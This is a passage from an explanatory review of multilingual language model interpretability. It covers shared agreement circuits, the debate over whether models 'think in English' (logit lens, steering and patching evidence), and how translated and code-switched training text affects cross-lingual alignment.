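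A head shared across languages may work partly with shared signals and partly with signals specific to one language. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) looks at the signals that pass between components when the multilingual model mGPT does the "Susan and Mary" task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The signals group mainly by sentence template, whatever the language, but within these groups they also cluster by language.

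### Agreement in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison using subject-verb agreement. Spanish changes the verb for almost every subject, as in "yo hablo" ("I speak") and "ella habla" ("she speaks"). Swedish uses "talar" for all of them. English falls in between, because most of its present-tense verbs change only after subjects like "she". The researchers tested 24 languages that mark agreement, four that don't (Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Chinese), and English, in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

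Each prompt names a verb, asks for its present tense and gives a pronoun. The researchers ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the pronoun, then copied the output of one attention head from the first run into the second. They measured how far this moved the model towards the verb form that fits the first pronoun:

recovery = (patched − original) / (target − original)

Each term is the model's preference for the correct ending over the competing one. The target is its preference in the first run, and the original is its preference in the second run before patching. Suppose the preference is 4 after "she" and −2 after "I", and copying one head raises the −2 to 1. The recovery is then 3/6, so this head accounts for half the difference. Repeating the calculation for every head gives a map of which heads matter for agreement, and the researchers correlated these maps between languages.

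Among the languages that mark agreement, the average correlation was 0.59. It was positive for every type of change tested, ranging from 0.50 ("they" to "we") to 0.69 ("I" to "you"). The similarity extended beyond a few closely related languages, although individual pairs varied widely. In a BLOOM model with saved checkpoints, it tended to grow during pretraining. It did not consistently increase with model size, unlike the overlap in features across languages, which was greater in Haiku than in its smaller relative.

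This formula doesn't work for Swedish, which has no competing ending. To include such languages, Gidi and colleagues also measured how much copying a head raises the score of the correct form. On this measure, languages with agreement resembled one another much more than they resembled languages without it. English was more similar to the first group when the verb had to change, as in "she speaks", than when it did not. This was true in all six models, although the difference was small in two.

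The Swedish result is less convincing than the change within English, which compares two sets of prompts in the same language. If the verb form stays the same whatever the pronoun, copying a head between the two runs has little to restore, and the resulting map may consist mostly of small, irregular effects. Such a map would correlate poorly with any other, even if Swedish and Spanish used the same heads to track the subject. The English comparison may have the same problem, since the verb ending doesn't change in one of its sets either.

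Gidi and colleagues also checked whether the shared heads distribute their attention similarly. They divided each head's attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and reported an average similarity of 0.93 between languages. With only three categories, that figure is hard to interpret, because the average divisions for languages with and without agreement have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 even though the researchers describe them as clearly different. The share of attention that the important heads direct to the pronoun is more informative, at about 29 per cent in languages with agreement compared with 18 per cent in the others.

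These findings all concern attention heads, in prompts that explicitly ask for a verb form and that the model completed correctly. The verb endings may depend on multilayer perceptrons, as the English past tense does in Qwen, and those perceptrons could be less widely shared.

### What selective sharing implies

Surface features don't explain the similarity well. Turkish and Hindi mark agreement with different endings in different scripts, so shared tokens can't account for much of it. The prompt layout can't either, because the Swedish prompts follow the same template. English also becomes more similar to the other languages with agreement when the subject changes, although its vocabulary and alphabet stay the same.

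If a model learned only to match equivalent expressions, "I speak" and "she speaks" should be about equally close to their Spanish counterparts, since both have ordinary translations. The English result therefore counts against this version of the translation-alignment explanation, but not decisively, because translated text might teach a model to match the English "-s" with a Spanish ending, and "I speak" has no ending to match. Translations in the training data might also explain why a multilingual model uses the same heads in several languages.

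The abstraction explanation fits best, but in a more modest form than a universal space of meanings. "I speak" means the same as the Swedish "jag talar" and the Spanish "yo hablo", yet only the Spanish verb needs an ending that depends on the subject. If the low similarity for Swedish is real, the shared circuit depends on a grammatical operation that some languages need and others don't. If the model reuses a procedure wherever it helps predict the next token, that would explain both this division between languages and why they share the step from small to large. Working only on language-independent meanings would not explain the division.

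This can be tested by measuring influence. An English passage with verbs like "she walks" should have more influence on the verb ending in a Spanish sentence about "ella" than an English passage with nearly the same meaning that uses "they walk". As in the earlier Paris example, a study would need to subtract the influence on the wrong Spanish ending.

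## Is the shared space neutral between languages, or is it English?

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "small" with "hot" in French and Chinese prompts, the features they inserted came from English text. The edit worked, so the three languages seem to share the concept, but it could still be an English concept that French and Chinese borrow. People often express this idea by saying that multilingual models "think in English", which can mean three different things:

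- Internal translation: the model turns its input into English, works on the English version and translates the result back.
- English-centred concepts: the model computes with shared concepts, but their activations lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.
- English as the default output: whatever form the concepts take, the model needs less extra computation to express them in English.

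A model could have language-neutral concepts and still produce English more easily, because its default output depends mainly on how the later layers turn those concepts into words.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

Much of the evidence comes from a technique called the logit lens. To predict a token, a model multiplies its last activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector per vocabulary entry. This gives each entry a score, called a logit, which the model converts into a probability. Activations have the same number of coordinates in every layer, so researchers can apply this final step to a middle layer and see which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

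*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. When the model was prompted to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the final layer gave the right character, but middle layers gave "flower", although the prompt contained no English. On average, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. This happened in all three sizes of Llama 2, both in translation and in filling in a missing word.

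This result depends on the vocabulary vectors as well as the activation, so it can look like internal translation even when the activation has no English component. In the earlier example with coordinates for coldness, English and Korean, suppose the activation is (3, 0, 1) when the model is about to complete the Korean sentence, and the vocabulary vectors are (2, 1, 0) for "cold" and (1, 0, 1) for "chagapda". The lens gives "cold" a score of 3 × 2 = 6 and "chagapda" a score of 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. If these were the only two words, "cold" would have a probability of 88 per cent, because its vocabulary vector has a larger coldness component. If later layers raise the Korean coordinate to 5, "chagapda" scores 8 while "cold" still scores 6.

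An activation that did contain English, such as (3, 2, 0), would also produce "cold", so the lens can't distinguish an activation that contains English from a neutral one whose nearest word is English. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, adds that training never prepares middle-layer activations for the final readout, so the lens can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers.

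### What the lens leaves out

Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the activations in the largest Llama 2 model pointed towards the vocabulary vectors. On a scale where a random vocabulary vector scores 100 per cent, the activations scored about 20 per cent until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30 per cent as Chinese overtook English. Much of the activation therefore has little effect on the lens, though it may contain context or instructions that later layers need.

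For this reason, Wendler and colleagues favour the view that the model uses English-centred concepts over the view that it translates internally. In their account, a middle-layer activation is close to all the words for a concept, and English words are closest because the model was trained on so much English. Whether the bias belongs to the concepts or the vocabulary is partly a matter of wording, since closeness is a relation between the two.

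The apparent detour through English may also be smaller when the vocabulary has a single token for the word in that language. When the task was just to repeat a word, the Chinese word became probable at about the same time as its English equivalent, while in German, French and Russian the English word came first. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian.

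Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three ways of identifying the language of the same activations. The first two were the ordinary logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that its activation better predicts the final layer's. The third, which did not use the vocabulary, used a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to learn where activations from each language usually lie, then calculated which language a new activation most resembled.

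The comparison used exam-style questions in ten languages other than English. The ordinary lens gave English considerably more probability than the other two methods did. The gap between the ordinary lens and the Gaussian mixture was especially clear for models such as Llama 3.1, between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. In those layers, the mixture already favoured the language of the question, while the lens still strongly favoured English.

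OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, showed a similar conflict. In nearly every layer, the Gaussian mixture confidently assigned the model's activations to one language, which rarely differed from the prompt's. Text decoded from the model was more likely to be in the wrong language. If OLMo 2 translated everything into English internally, activations from a Turkish prompt should have become similar to those from English text.

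The alternatives to the logit lens also have biases. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it could hide a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues didn't use it. The Gaussian mixture could respond to the part of an activation that encodes the prompt's language and miss an English-like concept alongside it. Bayazit and colleagues had no known correct answer to compare the methods against, so they couldn't determine which was best, but their results show that an English word from the logit lens is weak evidence of internal translation.

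### Does steering work better in English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger English bias, in which models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They had each of four models generate 720 sentences and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the model's layers. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B and 41 per cent in Aya 23 35B, which covers the most languages. Mandarin is the cleanest comparison because none of its words are spelled the same as their English equivalents.

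Nouns and verbs often appeared in English, but in Aya and Llama, prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did. A model that composed whole English sentences internally would need those words too, so this result fits English-centred concepts better than internal translation. However, it relies on the lens, and some differences between models may come from their vocabularies. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found in a case study on Japanese that Qwen-3 shifts towards English tokens in earlier layers than two other models. The paper treats such lens readings as suggestive rather than causal.

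Schut and colleagues also got more direct evidence by editing the models. They made steering vectors by subtracting one activation from another, such as the activation for "hate" from that for "love". Adding that difference to the model's activations should push its text towards love. They tested 72 target words in five languages and counted a success when the model used the target word in a coherent sentence. Vectors made from English generally worked better than those made from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that if the space were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

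Wu and colleagues did find roughly equal effects in Llama 3 when they steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text using either the English words "Good" and "Bad" or their equivalents in the language of the text. But the two studies measured different outcomes, and changing a passage's general tone is easier than producing a particular word. English-centred concepts might therefore matter more in the harder test.

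English vectors may also have worked better because a model trained on far more English may have more consistent activations for English words, so subtracting them could give a cleaner estimate of a neutral concept. A study could separate these explanations by comparing an English vector with an average of vectors from several other languages. In the concept-patching experiments on EuroLLM, averages that left out English usually worked at least as well as ordinary translation. Simple concepts therefore seem usable without an English component, at least in that model.

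Schut and colleagues also blended activations for the same question about a capital city in two languages:

blend = α × *h*("hoofdstad van Canada") + (1 − α) × *h*("capital of Canada")

The first phrase is Dutch for the second, and *h* is the activation. If each activation has a shared part for Ottawa and a separate part for the language, changing α should change the language of the answer but not the city. Accuracy stayed roughly between that of the two languages, which suggests that the languages share a representation of the fact. But the models tended to answer in English, as Schut and colleagues also report. This experiment is better evidence that English is the default output language than that the models translate internally.

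### Changing the dominant language

If the English readings come from the training mixture, a model with a different dominant language should produce different readings. Wu and colleagues found this in Baichuan 2, which was trained mainly on Chinese. When it processed English text, the logit lens favoured Chinese tokens in the earlier and middle layers. BLOOM's training data was more balanced, and no language clearly dominated its middle layers. The nearest tokens there were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, but a sentence and its translation still had more similar activations than unrelated sentences did. BLOOM's languages therefore shared representations that the lens couldn't read as any particular language.

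Wu and colleagues describe the shared space as "scaffolded" by the dominant language, meaning that researchers can use the lens to partly interpret it in that language. English words also appear when the input isn't in a human language. At the commas in Python lists, for example, Llama 2's middle layers gave the English word "and" a higher probability than the next piece of code. This may be because "and" is the vocabulary entry closest to the idea that another item follows, rather than because the model is translating Python into English.

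Baichuan, BLOOM and Llama differ in more than their training languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* makes a better-controlled comparison, using GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the training data, with the rest divided equally between German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Another model's training data contained equal amounts of those four languages and no English. The researchers trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages so it would not favour the dominant one.

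To find features in these models, they used a cross-layer transcoder, the type of network that supplied the features for Haiku's replacement model. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread across languages:

score = −Σ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ / log *L*

Here *p*ₗ is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language *l*, and *L* is the number of languages. A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all languages scores 1. With five languages, a feature split evenly between English and French scores 0.43.

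At every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model trained without an English training set had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so a shared middle space doesn't require English. This doesn't show that a model trained mostly on English also has neutral concepts.

A high score also doesn't prove that a feature represents a meaning, since a feature for commas could score just as high. The researchers partly address this by tracing prompts such as lists of the seasons, where they found groups of multilingual features related to the answer in the middle layers. Their claim that the shared space is a "fundamental architectural property" goes too far, because they trained only small models and the four-layer ones did not show the same rise and fall.

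They also report that 77 to 84 per cent of the features specific to other languages overlap with those specific to English, and that the overlap grows with English's share of the training data. These figures don't fit the paper's own definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of its active sequences are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if its active sequences were split exactly evenly between them. The figures are therefore poor evidence that the other languages converge on English.

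The training mixture did affect how well the models could use the shared features in a given language. For the prompt "The opposite of 'men' is", features for men and women helped the models reach the right answer. The Arabic version activated these features in the model trained on 50 per cent English, but not in the one trained on 90 per cent. When the researchers added the missing features to the latter, it answered correctly. Tokenization was part of the problem, because 89 per cent of the fragments that Arabic words were split into had no meaning on their own, compared with 58 per cent for English. The early layers had to reassemble the words before the model could use their meanings.

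The same study gives evidence that English is the default output. In the last layers, a few features were active on more than half of a language's tokens and helped select words in that language. Dominant languages had fewer of these features, perhaps because the model can produce those languages with a weaker signal. Replacing one language's features with another's made words in the new language more likely, although getting the right word usually required further changes. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Haiku. Its shared features connect more directly to English words, and words in other languages depend more on features that select the language.

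### When does the model settle on a language?

*Language Defaults Before Content* tests the timing using texts that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another. The researchers copied the final prompt token's activation from the successful run into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. When the successful run's target language was English, 68 to 94 per cent of outputs switched to English, depending on the pair of translation directions.

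| Model | Switch to English begins | Content begins to transfer | Specific target language is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | layer 16 | layer 17 | layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | layer 18 | layer 19 | layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | layer 13 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

The switch to English alone doesn't show that English is the default, because the copied activation came from a prompt that asked for English. Comparing it with switches to other languages is more informative. In Gemma, switches to languages such as Russian, Chinese and Hindi mostly began around layers 22 to 24 and worked less often than switches to English. A prompt that asked for Khmer switched to Chinese in up to 44 per cent of cases, while one that asked for Ukrainian switched to Russian in only 8 per cent. English, and apparently other well-represented languages in Latin script, can therefore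 take over the output earlier and more easily.

The researchers also applied the logit lens to prompts for translation from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian. The combined probability of English function words rose from about 1 per cent at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent by layer 33. English words seem to become likely before the prediction shifts to Norwegian. However, the English source text may have contributed to the rise.

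Activations from unrelated text cause the switch about as well as activations from matching text, so the cause carries little or no information about what to say. It resembles a language setting more than an English draft of the answer, although the order in the table would also fit internal translation, in which an English version comes before the final language. *Language Defaults Before Content* cautions that copying an activation shows what information is available at that point, which may not be where the model computes it.

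### Would influence from English be stronger?

The influence score for a pair of texts, g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z), stays the same when *z* and *q* swap places, as long as researchers calculate both gradients in the same way. None of the three claims about English changes this. English can still have more influence in total because there is more of it. Llama 2's training text contained about 690 English tokens for every Chinese one, so adding up influence over the whole corpus could make English look dominant even if the model's concepts were neutral.

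The claims do make predictions about how influence between languages compares with influence within one. As an extreme case of English-centred concepts, suppose that English text uses only the coldness coordinate, with an activation of (3, 0, 0), while Korean text also uses a Korean coordinate, with an activation of (3, 0, 1). The two activations overlap by 9. The English activation overlaps with itself by 9, and the Korean one with itself by 10. If the error signals are equally similar, Korean and English documents would influence an English query equally, but an English document would influence a Korean query only 90 per cent as much as a Korean document would.

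If the model translates internally through English, we would expect a similar imbalance. Korean queries need the steps that translate into and out of Korean, and Korean documents would help train those steps while English documents would not. Influence between Korean and French would also depend on how well the model connects each language to English. If the model instead used English-centred concepts, Korean and French could still be connected more directly.

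If English is only the default output, the imbalance should be mostly in the later layers and in what the model writes. The model could express something it learned from a Korean document in English with little further processing, but to express something it learned from an English document in Korean, it would also need the features that select Korean words. The Arabic result suggests another obstacle at the input, because English training may help build shared features that a question in Arabic fails to activate.

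So when the amount of data is equal, all three claims predict that influence towards English will be at least as strong as influence from it, relative to influence within the receiving language. Existing influence studies don't test this well. The cross-lingual test by Grosse and colleagues covers only influence from English passages to other languages. Choenni and colleagues compared languages in both directions, but English's slight advantage on their paraphrase task may come from the dataset's English origins.

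## Does sharing depend on translated or mixed-language text in the training data?

If a model shares concept representations across languages because it trained on translations, a model trained without translations should represent each language separately. To test this, researchers first have to find the translations in the training data, and web text contains far more of them than most people once assumed.

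### Foreign text in English corpora

Models trained on supposedly English text often do surprisingly well in other languages. To find out why, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over six popular English corpora. Other languages often made up less than 1 per cent of the text, but in a large corpus that could still amount to hundreds of millions of tokens. Even C4 contained a lot of non-English text, although its creators had tried to filter it out. Blevins and Zettlemoyer sampled 200 supposedly non-English lines from C4 and found that 22 mixed English with another language and 4 contained translations.

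RoBERTa, an English model, tended to identify parts of speech better in languages that had more text accidentally included in its training data, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 for its two sizes. The correlations were weaker for BERT and T5, two other English models.

These correlations don't show which part of the foreign text helped. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, for text that combined English with any of 44 other languages. They found that 1.4 per cent of the documents or fragments were bilingual and 0.34 per cent contained at least one translated sentence pair, for a total of over 30 million pairs. Languages with more monolingual text also had more translated text (correlation 0.94). A model whose training data happens to include a lot of German has therefore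 probably been trained on a lot of German translations too.

To test the effect of translations in the training data, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models on samples of the same data. They replaced the examples that contained translations, about 0.5 per cent of the total, with other bilingual text. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short sequences of words it shares with a human one. The replacement lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 12.5 to 5.1 when it translated from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples in the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2.

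Another 8-billion-parameter model, trained almost entirely on English, still scored 17.3, but it could translate only from languages in Latin script. It may have relied on words that resemble English ones, or on non-English text that the filter missed. Larger models seem to need less translated text to learn to translate, but these scores don't measure how closely the models' representations of different languages matched.

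### Removing bilingual documents

Shao and colleagues measured both translation and alignment. They trained twelve models with 1.35 billion parameters, one for each combination of three language pairs and the four versions of the corpus described earlier. Each corpus started with 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of German, Spanish or French. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over both translation directions.

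| Language paired with English | Full corpus | Bilingual documents removed | Only parallel documents restored | Only code-switched documents restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20.4 | 9.8 | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| Spanish | 19.6 | 7.5 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| French | 27.0 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 18.1 |

The reported overall averages are 22.3, 9.8, 20.2 and 12.4. The last three are slightly lower than the averages of the scores for individual translation directions, but the pattern is the same. Removing about 2 per cent of the documents cut translation quality by more than half. Restoring the parallel documents, about one in seven of those removed, recovered most of the lost quality.

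In Shao and colleagues' experiments, restoring code-switched documents recovered about half of the loss for Spanish and a third for French, but little for German. They conclude that these documents contribute little, which is true only for German. The amount of code-switched text doesn't explain the difference between languages, because the German corpus had the most. With only one model for each combination, some of the difference may be chance.

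Part of the drop in BLEU comes from answers in the wrong language rather than from how the model represents meaning. When asked to translate 1,000 English sentences into German, the model trained on the full corpus answered in German 87 per cent of the time. The model trained without bilingual documents did so 44 per cent of the time, and most of its other answers were in English. Parallel documents may teach a model to recognise a request for translation, as well as which words correspond. But even among answers in German, the model trained without bilingual documents scored only 7.7 BLEU, compared with 17.4 for the model trained on the full corpus.

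Scores on tests of reasoning and language understanding changed little. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that cross-lingual understanding doesn't need bilingual data, but most of these tests use one language at a time. A German question about an everyday situation tests what the model learned from German text, nearly all of which the filter left in place. A model that kept German and English completely separate could do just as well. Some scores were also close to chance. On the paraphrase test, where guessing gets about 50 per cent, the models scored between 48 and 56.

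Two of the question-answering tests did mix languages. In one, the question and answer were in a different language from the passage. The proportion of exactly correct answers fell from 30.4 to 27.5 per cent without bilingual documents, and rose to 31.7 per cent when the researchers restored the parallel ones. In the other test, only the question was in a different language, and accuracy rose slightly without bilingual documents, from 21.7 to 23.2 per cent. This suggests that the model could still understand a question in another language without that training data, but had a little more trouble answering in a language other than the passage's.

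### Why sentences can match when words do not

To explain why translation suffered so much more than other tasks, Shao and colleagues measured alignment separately for sentences and words. For 3,000 sentences, they checked how often the translation had the most similar activation of all the candidates. They then repeated the test with 2,000 pairs of single words. The table shows the percentage of correct matches in three of the models' 24 layers, numbered from 0.

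| Layer | Sentences, full corpus | Sentences, filtered corpus | Words, full corpus | Words, filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 68.7 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 |

A model can match sentences well even if its alignment of words is poor, because each sentence contains many clues. If the activation for each word were slightly off in a random, independent direction, averaging over a sentence of 20 words would reduce the error by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. The sentences came from news text, so many probably also contained names and numbers that look the same in both languages. Matching sentences is also easier because the wrong sentences are about different things, while the wrong words may include some closely related to the right one.

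The filtered model's translations contain this kind of error. When translating "He's a hero to his kids and his wife", it used "Familie" ("family") instead of "Kinder" ("children"). In another sentence it left out "immediately". Influence between languages might become less precise in the same way. If the activations for "kids" and "Familie" overlap almost as much as those for "kids" and "Kinder", training on an English text about children could make both German words more likely.

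The word results are the clearest evidence so far that bilingual text helps align languages. They also show that it isn't the only cause, because the filtered model still matched 55 per cent of the words in its middle layer. Some of these words may match because they resemble their translations, as "Familie" does, and others because the filter missed some bilingual text. Shao and colleagues report alignment only for the full and filtered corpora, so it's unclear whether the parallel documents that restored translation also restored word alignment.

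### Does adding more translations help?

*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* examines the effect of adding translations. The researchers trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, 80 per cent English and 20 per cent Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the data. Finnish is a demanding test because it is unrelated to English and has a very different grammar.

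The main measure of alignment is based on directions in the English and Finnish activations along which translations vary together. A score of 1 would mean that they vary together perfectly. The scores of all four models peaked at about 0.7 in the middle layers, well above an untrained model's score and above the score for randomly paired sentences.

However, this measure is unaffected by any fixed linear transformation between the languages. In Doshi and colleagues' terms, it detects similarity but not alignment, so it can't show whether the two languages use the same coordinates.

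Another of their tests does depend on shared coordinates. The researchers used translated sentences to calculate a vector that shifts activations from English towards Finnish. They added it to every layer while the model continued a short English story, and had another language model rate the coherence of the Finnish continuation from 1 to 4. If the two languages stored meanings in different coordinates, the shift should produce Finnish that had little to do with the story. The continuations scored between 2.2 and 2.5, compared with about 3 when the models continued a Finnish version of the story without the vector. The gap was about 0.57 points both for the model trained with no added translations and for the one trained with 5 per cent.

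The amount of parallel data did seem to matter early in training. During roughly the first fifth, the model with the most translations had the smallest gap and the model with none had the largest. Translations may therefore help languages align sooner without changing how closely they eventually align.

The model with 0 per cent added translations was almost certainly trained on some anyway. The researchers describe filters for low-quality text but none for bilingual pages, and they acknowledge that their web text may have contained translations. This text came from the same family of web collections that Shao and colleagues used, in which roughly 0.3 per cent of documents were parallel. At that rate, 200 billion tokens would include about half a billion tokens of parallel documents. A similar share was enough to double BLEU in the filtered models, so the effect of translations on alignment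 could have levelled off before the researchers added any.

To keep the subject matter comparable, the researchers also drew 5 per cent of every model's data from their collection of translated sentences, which gave the models a second source of related text. The 0 per cent model was apparently trained on its share without the translations alongside. The experiment therefore shows that extra sentence pairs add little to ordinary web text, but not that English and Finnish would align without any translations.

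### Code-switching across scripts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, found a much larger effect for English and Chinese. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens of English and only 600 million of Chinese. They defined code-switching broadly enough to include a Chinese article that just mentions "Microsoft", as well as a word or sentence followed by its translation in brackets, which Shao and colleagues might have counted as parallel text. About half of the Chinese documents met this definition, compared with 0.4 per cent of the English ones.

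The researchers replaced all of these documents with monolingual ones. An alignment score based on whether sentences are closest to their own translations fell from 0.66 to 0.43, and perplexity on Chinese Wikipedia rose from 40.5 to 66.0. As a control, they replaced the same number of monolingual documents with other monolingual documents, and the score stayed at 0.66.

The control rules out an effect of swapping documents in general, but not an effect of the new documents' topics. Chinese articles with no English words probably cover less technology and science. A model trained only on such articles might do worse on Wikipedia whether or not code-switching helps languages align. The filter also removed English names from the Chinese text, along with many of the tokens the languages shared. Some of the drop in alignment may therefore support the surface explanation.

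Wang and colleagues also tested each type of code-switching separately. Sentences that switched language without repeating the original reduced perplexity in Chinese the most, even though they made up only about 2 per cent of the mixed-language segments in the Chinese corpus, while sentences followed by their translations reduced it the least. The researchers suggest that a model attends less to the Chinese version when the English is also present.

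A model can learn that two words correspond from a sentence that mixes languages, even without a translation. Suppose the Chinese word for "mirror" appears in an English sentence, as in "She looked at her face in the jingzi." The model can predict "jingzi" using the same activations that would otherwise predict "mirror". Training then strengthens the connection between those activations and "jingzi", so that both words become ways to express the same concept.

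The researchers created more text like this by replacing words in English documents. Adding 100 million Chinese tokens in this way raised average accuracy on Chinese tests from 41.4 to 43.1 per cent, about as much as adding 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese, though the ordinary Chinese improved perplexity far more. The artificial text also depended on translation, because the model that chose the replacements had been trained to do so on parallel sentences. The experiment shows that correspondences between languages can help even when the text contains no visible translations, but it doesn't show that languages can align without being given correspondences.

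Rooryck, Cai and colleagues ran the best-controlled of these experiments in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026). They trained models with about 98 million parameters on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese, and repeated each condition with eight random seeds. In the main code-switched corpus, a language model had translated some words in a third of the text and about half of the sentences in another third. The table shows how often a sentence's translation was its closest match among 997 candidates, averaged over the later layers. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

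| Training text | English–Dutch | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual documents | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| Switched words and sentences | 88.8% | 65.5% |
| Switched words only | 85.5% | 48.1% |
| Switched sentences only | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| Documents followed by translations | 86.0% | 25.3% |
| Random foreign words inserted | 76.2% | 4.2% |

English and Dutch aligned well without any deliberate mixing, so code-switching could improve their alignment only slightly. It mattered far more for English and Chinese. Random foreign words didn't help either pair, which means that the foreign words have to make sense in context, not just appear in the same document. Whole translated documents helped English and Chinese about half as much as switched words or sentences did, perhaps because corresponding expressions were further apart.

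Even without code-switching, the Chinese model showed some alignment between the languages. The correct translation of an English sentence typically ranked about 105th out of 997, compared with about 499th if the order were random. Rooryck and colleagues therefore describe code-switching as improving a rough alignment that already exists.

To test whether the model had learned more than a list of matching words, they also compared words that had been switched against words that had never been involved in a word-level switch. Code-switching moved the correct translation up the ranking by 6.4 percentile points for the first group and 4.5 for the second. The second group shouldn't have improved if the model had only memorised the pairs it saw, so this is some evidence that mixed-language text can bring whole vocabularies closer together. But words in the second group could still have appeared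 in the switched sentences, so the model may have had other opportunities to learn them.

Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, got a different result with models of the same design. They replaced about 10 per cent of words with dictionary translations, ignoring the meaning of the sentence. The rate of correct matches between English sentences and their Dutch translations rose from 13.9 to 30.5 per cent in their best condition. For Chinese translations, it fell from 5.6 to between 2.6 and 2.8 per cent.

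The researchers had built the dictionaries from a small collection of subtitles, and they suggest that errors in them may have done more harm in Chinese. Replacing "bank" with the Chinese word for a riverbank in a sentence about money, for instance, would be closer to inserting a random word than to natural code-switching. The two studies also measured alignment differently. Rooryck and colleagues corrected for sentences that are close to almost everything:

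adjusted similarity = 2 × cos(*a*, *b*) − *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)

Here *r*(*a*) is the average similarity between sentence *a* and its ten closest sentences in the other language, and *r*(*b*) is the same for *b*. Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn seem to have ranked sentences by the uncorrected cosine similarity of their averaged token embeddings. They found that code-switching made English and Chinese words more similar whether or not the words were translations of each other, which would raise average similarity without making the right match easier to find. Their method may explain why even their Dutch baseline was so low, but not why code-switching lowered the Chinese score.

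### Better alignment with few gains on tests

Closer alignment doesn't always make a model much better at other tasks. In experiments by Rooryck and colleagues, code-switching increased correct matches between English and Chinese more than tenfold. But the average score on a large set of language tests rose only from 46.36 to 46.72 when the models trained first on text with switched words, then on text with switched sentences, and finally on monolingual text. When the training text was in random order, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

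Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, tested whether placing a document next to its translation helps. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English documents and their machine translations into French or Swahili. They gave one model each document together with its translation, and gave another the same texts separately. Because both models were trained on translations, the comparison isolates the effect of placing them next to the originals.

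Training on joined documents taught the model to make better use of a translation. The researchers gave each model the first eight sentences of a news article in one language and measured how well it predicted the same passage in the other language. Access to the matching sentences reduced the loss by 1.00 to 1.32 nats per token for models that had trained on joined documents at some stage, compared with 0.72 to 0.87 for the model trained only on separate documents. A reduction of 1 nat means the model gives the correct token about 2.7 times as much probability.

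The researchers also blocked attention to the matching sentences in the middle eight layers. For French passages, this raised the loss by 0.62 to 0.73 nats in models that had seen joined documents, but by only 0.40 in the model that had not. So training on joined documents seems to have made the models rely more on attention to find the corresponding text.

But scores on tests of general language understanding didn't consistently improve, and the two French models scored within 1.64 percentage points of each other on average. The model trained on joined documents was worse at predicting text in one language when no translation was provided. Huang, Lu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and testing. When a French document follows its English original, the model can rely on the English for the content and has less need to predict the next words from the French alone.

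A second stage of training on separate documents largely removed this disadvantage. After 120 billion tokens, the English–French results were:

| Training | Average accuracy on understanding tests | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Separate documents only | 47.74% | 19.25 |
| Joined documents only | 46.18% | 14.23 |
| Joined, then separate | 47.79% | 34.03 |

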